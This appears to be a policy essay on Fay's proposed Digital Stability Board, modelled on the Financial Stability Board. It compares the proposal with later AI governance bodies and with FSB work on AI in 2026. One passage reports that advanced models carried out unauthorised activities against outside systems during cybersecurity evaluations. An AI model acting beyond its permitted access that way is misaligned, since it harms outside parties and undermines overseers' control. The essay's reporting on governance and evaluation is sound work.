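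Haggart tests the trilemma on four proposals, including Facebook's Oversight Board and a speech by Emmanuel Macron, but not on the Digital Stability Board. He prefers Macron's approach, in which democratic countries cooperate but keep their own rules, with a minimal set of international "traffic rules" for where national systems meet.

Fay's provision for national variation fits this quite well. A board that helped different systems work together would give up some uniformity to preserve democratic control. If it tried to enforce detailed rules everywhere, it would face the trilemma. Fay's position is somewhat strained, though, because he also thinks that a single global internet economy brings the greatest benefits and warns against splintering it.

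Fay's proposal for open membership is harder to reconcile with Haggart's view. He thought the board would need a diverse membership to be legitimate. Haggart follows Rodrik in arguing that non-democratic governments should not have the same rights in the international order, because their citizens have not chosen the rules. Excluding China would make it easier to agree on content, but Drezner thinks that economic governance now needs China's agreement to be truly global.

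Lupo-Pasini also offers two alternatives that need less agreement. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's rules as good enough. He doubts this would work for harmful content, because users in a strict country would get the weaker protection of the platform's home country. Alternatively, a country can apply its own rules to any platform that reaches its users. He thinks this protects users best, but it leaves companies with different obligations in each market. Neither approach needs a Digital Stability Board, although a board could help countries learn from the results.

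### Advanced AI: a closer match

The comparison looks stronger for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Governments that disagree about blasphemy or hate speech can still agree that a model should not escape its operators' control or help terrorists build a biological weapon. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

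This is closer to banking, where regulators agreed because they all believed that low capital was dangerous, according to one account Lupo-Pasini discusses. The problem Drezner describes with sockets may also be less of an obstacle, because many countries have few established rules for advanced AI and so would have less to undo.

Rivalry is the main difficulty with the comparison. Fay himself described the United States and China as competing "head-to-head for supremacy" in data and AI. A country that tightens its capital rules may lose some banking business to its competitors, but one that slows its AI development may fear losing a military advantage, so it would want much stronger assurance that its rivals were doing the same. The American threat to Japanese banks worked because those banks needed the US market, but it is much less clear what would persuade a great power to accept limits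 on AI it considers vital to its security.

Measurement is another problem. Bank supervisors can argue about how to calculate a bank's capital, but they roughly agree on what it is for. AI supervisors would have to judge what a model might do in situations nobody has tested, and how well its safeguards would work. The FSB has also been able to learn from past crises. Governments might not get a second chance after the worst AI accidents, so they would have to agree on precautions before a disaster gave them the political will.

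These arguments support a narrower board than the one Fay designed, which had a very wide remit that included AI. A board for severe AI risks alone could make better use of the banking precedent, because its members would at least be trying to prevent the same thing.

### Could existing bodies do it?

Fay had already rejected the IMF and the World Bank as too busy and lacking expertise. In 2021 he and Medhora added that even together, the Bretton Woods institutions did not cover the full range of digital issues. Lupo-Pasini's account supports them on the lack of coordination. He writes that internet governance is split among several organisations, including the Internet Governance Forum and the private body that manages domain names, and that none of them brings regulators together as the Basel Committee does.

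This shows that somebody should coordinate the work, but not that a new institution has to do it. The IMF and the World Bank are also the easiest candidates to dismiss. The OECD is a stronger candidate, since Fay and Medhora already wanted to use its peer reviews. They did not explain why the G20 could not give the OECD a broader mandate and more members. One possible reason is that countries outside the OECD would see it as a rich countries' club, and Fay was eager to give those countries a voice.

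Fay wrote that digital reform needed a new institution, as financial reform had. But in 2009 the G20 strengthened the existing Financial Stability Forum instead of creating an entirely new body. That precedent supports expanding an existing body at least as much as it supports founding a Digital Stability Board.

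## Later citations, similar proposals and the bodies that exist in 2026

After 2021 the debate about new international bodies moved from platforms to AI, and the Digital Stability Board mostly dropped out of it. Apart from Fay's and Balsillie's own work and the CERRE report, searches by name turn up only one later work that credits the idea, a memo from about 2023 titled *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. In it, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes that the G20 set up a forum on generative AI. SCSP writes in an endnote that Fay "has led the way in exploring adapting the FSB structure" to the digital world, and cites his 2019 essay and a paper from 2022. The memo does not use the board's name. Other authors may have borrowed the idea without naming or crediting it.

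Even CIGI has published work on AI institutions that leaves the board out. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposed that donors fund a temporary body for three years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and then perhaps hand it over to the UN. The body's 50 to 60 experts would help governments write compatible AI laws and help standards organisations work together, which is close to what Fay and Girard wanted the board to do. But the paper mentions neither Fay nor the FSB, and the models it lists come from civil aviation, nuclear energy, climate science, telecommunications and the fight against money laundering. Harris and Deb wrote in their own names, so the omission does not mean that CIGI had dropped the board.

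*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a much broader survey for the Institute for Law and AI, also does not mention the board in its main text. The survey reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. Maas and Villalobos give the FSB as an example of the "stabilization and emergency response" model, which covers bodies that look for weaknesses across a system, warn of emergencies and coordinate the response. They found only two AI proposals of this kind, a Global Foresight Observatory and a Geotechnology Stability Board, and few critiques because there were so few proposals. They suggest one objection themselves, that an international response might come too late once a dangerous system is in use.

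That label covers only part of what the FSB does. Much of its work is coordinating standards and checking whether members apply them, which the review treats as a separate model, "coordination of policy and regulation". Critics have said more about this model. They doubt that such a body could update its standards fast enough, give states a reason to take part, or settle which problems to cover. These objections all apply to Fay's board.

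The review also cites research by von Ingersleben, who found that technical experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. This finding supports Fay and Medhora's decision to start with technical standards, but it also suggests that the universal declaration on AI ethics Fay wanted in 2019 would be harder to achieve.

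### Other proposals based on financial regulation

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed the Geotechnology Stability Board in 2023. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, the board would try to keep relations between countries stable while AI changes quickly. It would coordinate national regulators and international standard setters, much as the FSB does, and would help stop companies from moving their headquarters to escape regulation. Maas and Villalobos do not connect it with Fay's proposal in their review, and the names are probably similar because both boards are modelled on the FSB.

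Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal differs from the Digital Stability Board in two main ways. It has a separate scientific body and separate arrangements between the United States and China, whereas Fay put almost everything into one organisation. Its board might also govern open-source AI and block uploads of highly dangerous models. The FSB has no comparable power over financial products. The board would have to act before a model's release because, as Harris and Deb point out, people can download an open model, modify it and run it in secret. A board like the FSB could agree on the rule for blocking uploads, but national authorities would have to enforce it within hours or days.

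SCSP's forum is closer to Fay's 2021 design. It would start under the G20, bring together governments, companies and civil society, and agree on soft law for national regulators to apply. But it would cover only generative AI, mainly criminal or terrorist misuse, serious social harms such as discrimination, and uses that infringe other countries' sovereignty, such as foreign influence operations. SCSP wanted China to take part, partly to discourage it from rallying other countries behind rival rules.

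SCSP also specified voting and funding arrangements, which Fay's plan had left out. Any country that was home to a generative AI company above a set threshold of computing power could be a founding member, even if it was outside the G20. The companies would also be full voting members. States together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many of these companies it had.

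Suppose a forum had 26 member countries, of which one had ten qualifying companies, another had six, four had one each, and 20 had none. If every company had an equal vote, which SCSP does not specify, the first country's government would hold a sixth of all votes and its companies another sixth. The second country's government and companies would together hold a fifth. The two countries and their companies would therefore have more than half the votes, while the 20 governments without a qualifying company would share a third.

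The rule keeps governments ahead of companies, as SCSP intended, but it counts a strong AI industry twice. Countries outside the American, European and Chinese data realms would have less say under this system, although Fay wanted them to have more.

For enforcement, SCSP relied on peer reviews of national regulators and on investors, who might avoid countries with bad reviews. Its example was Pakistan, which had been put on the "grey list" of countries under closer watch by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body against money laundering. It is not clear that this would work for AI, because banks that deal with a grey-listed country risk breaking the law themselves, while an investor in AI might welcome loose rules. Governments would pay most of the forum's costs, because SCSP feared that mainly private funding would let companies capture it.

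Microsoft, one of the companies that a digital board would help to regulate, has also looked at the FSB. Its 2024 study *Global Governance* examines what AI policy can learn from existing institutions. One chapter covers the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel Committee and the FATF. The other case studies cover civil aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy and climate science. The study compares models and does not propose a new board, so it has no members or powers to compare with those in Fay's proposal.

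*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows the tools of bank regulation instead of the FSB's structure. "Macro-prudential" rules protect the financial system as a whole, for example by making banks build up extra capital in good times. The proposal would apply this approach to the most advanced AI models. A public coordinator would collect standardized reports and use numerical measures of safety buffers to give early warning of trouble. The design draws on Basel III, the tiers into which regulators sort the largest banks, and American stress tests.

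This attempts to give AI supervisors something like a capital ratio, which they currently lack. The paper's author also acknowledges that politics can affect the financial arrangements being copied. American authorities tightened their framework for designating systemically important firms in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change.

### Who does the board's work in 2026

Several organisations now do parts of the job that Fay and Medhora described in their 2021 brief. The UN bodies and the national AI institutes in the table were all set up after it was published.

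| Function in the 2021 design | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordinate policy | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Coordinate technical standards | Standards organisations, each mainly for its own work |
| Monitor implementation | OECD, through voluntary company reports |
| Assess vulnerabilities | UN scientific panel and national AI institutes |
| Test new rules | National regulators |
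| Spread knowledge to countries with few experts | UN, in part |

Both UN bodies stem from recommendations in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body wanted governments to meet twice a year, but the Global Dialogue is annual, according to NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). Its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Chesterman and Hall emphasise in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that every country has a seat, which makes the Dialogue far more inclusive than the G20.

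The advisory body wanted the dialogue to help countries exchange good practice, reach common understandings and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. It did not propose that the dialogue adopt standards or that members submit to inspection. Such a dialogue resembles the old Financial Stability Forum more than the FSB.

The need to coordinate standards has grown since Girard wrote about it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted three AI standards from the main international organisations in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024. These organisations had not agreed on definitions of common terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", so two standards could both require a "fair" system but test for different things. The advisory body recommended a standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. Fay had suggested a very similar inventory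 five years earlier, as one of his board's first steps.

Monitoring is the weakest part. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme in which AI companies report on how they follow a G7 code of conduct. Both the reporting and the code are voluntary, so the scheme falls well short of the reviews of platforms that Fay and Medhora proposed. Governments also have no general system for reviewing one another's AI rules the way FSB members review one another's financial rules.

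Much more work is under way to assess risks. The UN's scientific panel was due to present a preliminary report at the Geneva meeting. The advisory body had recommended that such a panel survey AI's capabilities and risks every year and issue extra reports when new dangers emerge. The panel's members would serve as individual experts, so they could speak more freely than officials but could not commit their governments to act on their findings.

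The national AI institutes work more directly with the technology. They grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley, and their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chesterman and Hall write that the network is developing shared methods for measuring and evaluating AI.

Such tests can reveal serious problems. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that advanced models carried out unauthorised activities against outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations at the UK's AI Security Institute and three AI companies. These tests show what a model can do, but a vulnerabilities assessment in the FSB's sense would also examine which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same software, and what would happen if it failed everywhere at once. The institutes also generally do not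 deal with the ranking of social media posts or competition between platforms, which were central to Fay's original proposal.

Individual countries still do most of the testing of new rules. Harris and Deb suggested that their proposed institution develop a prototype licensing system for AI, so that a working version would be ready when the first countries made licences compulsory. This resembles the rule-testing that Fay and Medhora wanted, but nobody has set up the institution.

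The advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them. The Global Dialogue gives those 118 countries a forum. The advisory body also recommended a fund and a network to build expertise in countries that lack it, because a government that cannot test a model or judge a draft standard gains little from attending.

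### One coordinator or a network of bodies?

This division of labour may be better than a single board. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that by March 2024 the search for one global AI institution had faded, and many people expected several overlapping ones instead. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) welcomed this and called efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a varied and fast-moving technology.

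Kerry and colleagues take as their model the internet, which has no central governing body. If one forum stalls, others can carry on, and governments can see which approaches work. Different problems also need different partners. A broad consensus on military AI requires the United States and China to agree, for example, whereas allies with similar interests can cooperate more closely on other subjects. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the internet is also a warning, because its networks magnified harmful information and engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

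Kerry and colleagues mainly argued against a central regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI had suggested. A board modelled on the FSB would be much looser and could be one hub in the network that Kerry and colleagues describe. Fay's 2019 version would fit this role fairly well, but the 2021 version would be harder to fit in because it has its own standards group and reviews companies.

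The case for networks is also incomplete, because overlapping bodies provide a backup only if at least two of them do the same job, and some jobs are done by none. For example, a dozen forums can discuss AI principles without any of them checking whether governments have kept their promises.

Chesterman and Hall, who were both involved in the UN advisory body, think the present arrangements are too weak and want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build up their regulators, but it would not license every model. These functions overlap heavily with Fay's list, but Chesterman and Hall look to the UN, whereas Fay and Medhora looked to the G20. They would let a coalition of willing countries begin without the United States and China, though they consider both indispensable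 in the long run.

They were responding to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called that month for a US-led forum and left out the UN. On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). An FSB-style board could form part of such a framework, but so could an agency or a network of existing bodies.

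### How far the FSB itself can go

The FSB has meanwhile started to work on AI within finance, and in June 2026 it asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. According to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, the first four cover governance across the whole institution, the next six cover managing risks as it develops and uses AI, and the last two cover cyber risks and reliance on outside suppliers. A bank's directors can ask an AI company hard questions before buying its model, but the practices do not tell the company how to build or release it.

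At the end of August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey went further in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, writing that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). The most immediate concern was cyberattacks. Many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers, so an attack on one supplier could disrupt them all. According to Martin, Bailey wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing left on them. He also warned that many countries lacked safeguards on the development and release of advanced models, and called for coordinated measures to close the gaps.

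The letter also covered AI as an investment risk. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), the letter raised the concern that AI companies and large cloud providers invest in one another, so losses at one could spread to the rest. The FSB has experience with this kind of risk, and its members supervise many of the banks and markets involved. Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that in October the FSB still listed AI among its main risks, along with private credit and volatile government bonds.

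The FSB announced in August that it was considering what it could do about the release of models "within its mandate and expertise". It can write standards only for the financial sector. If a new model made it easy to break into a cloud service that banks and hospitals both use, the FSB could recommend that banks keep backups and rehearse a long outage. It could not do the same for the hospitals, and it has no authority to ask the developer to delay the model. Bailey could only urge governments to act, in a letter to finance ministers and central bankers, most of whom do not regulate AI developers either.
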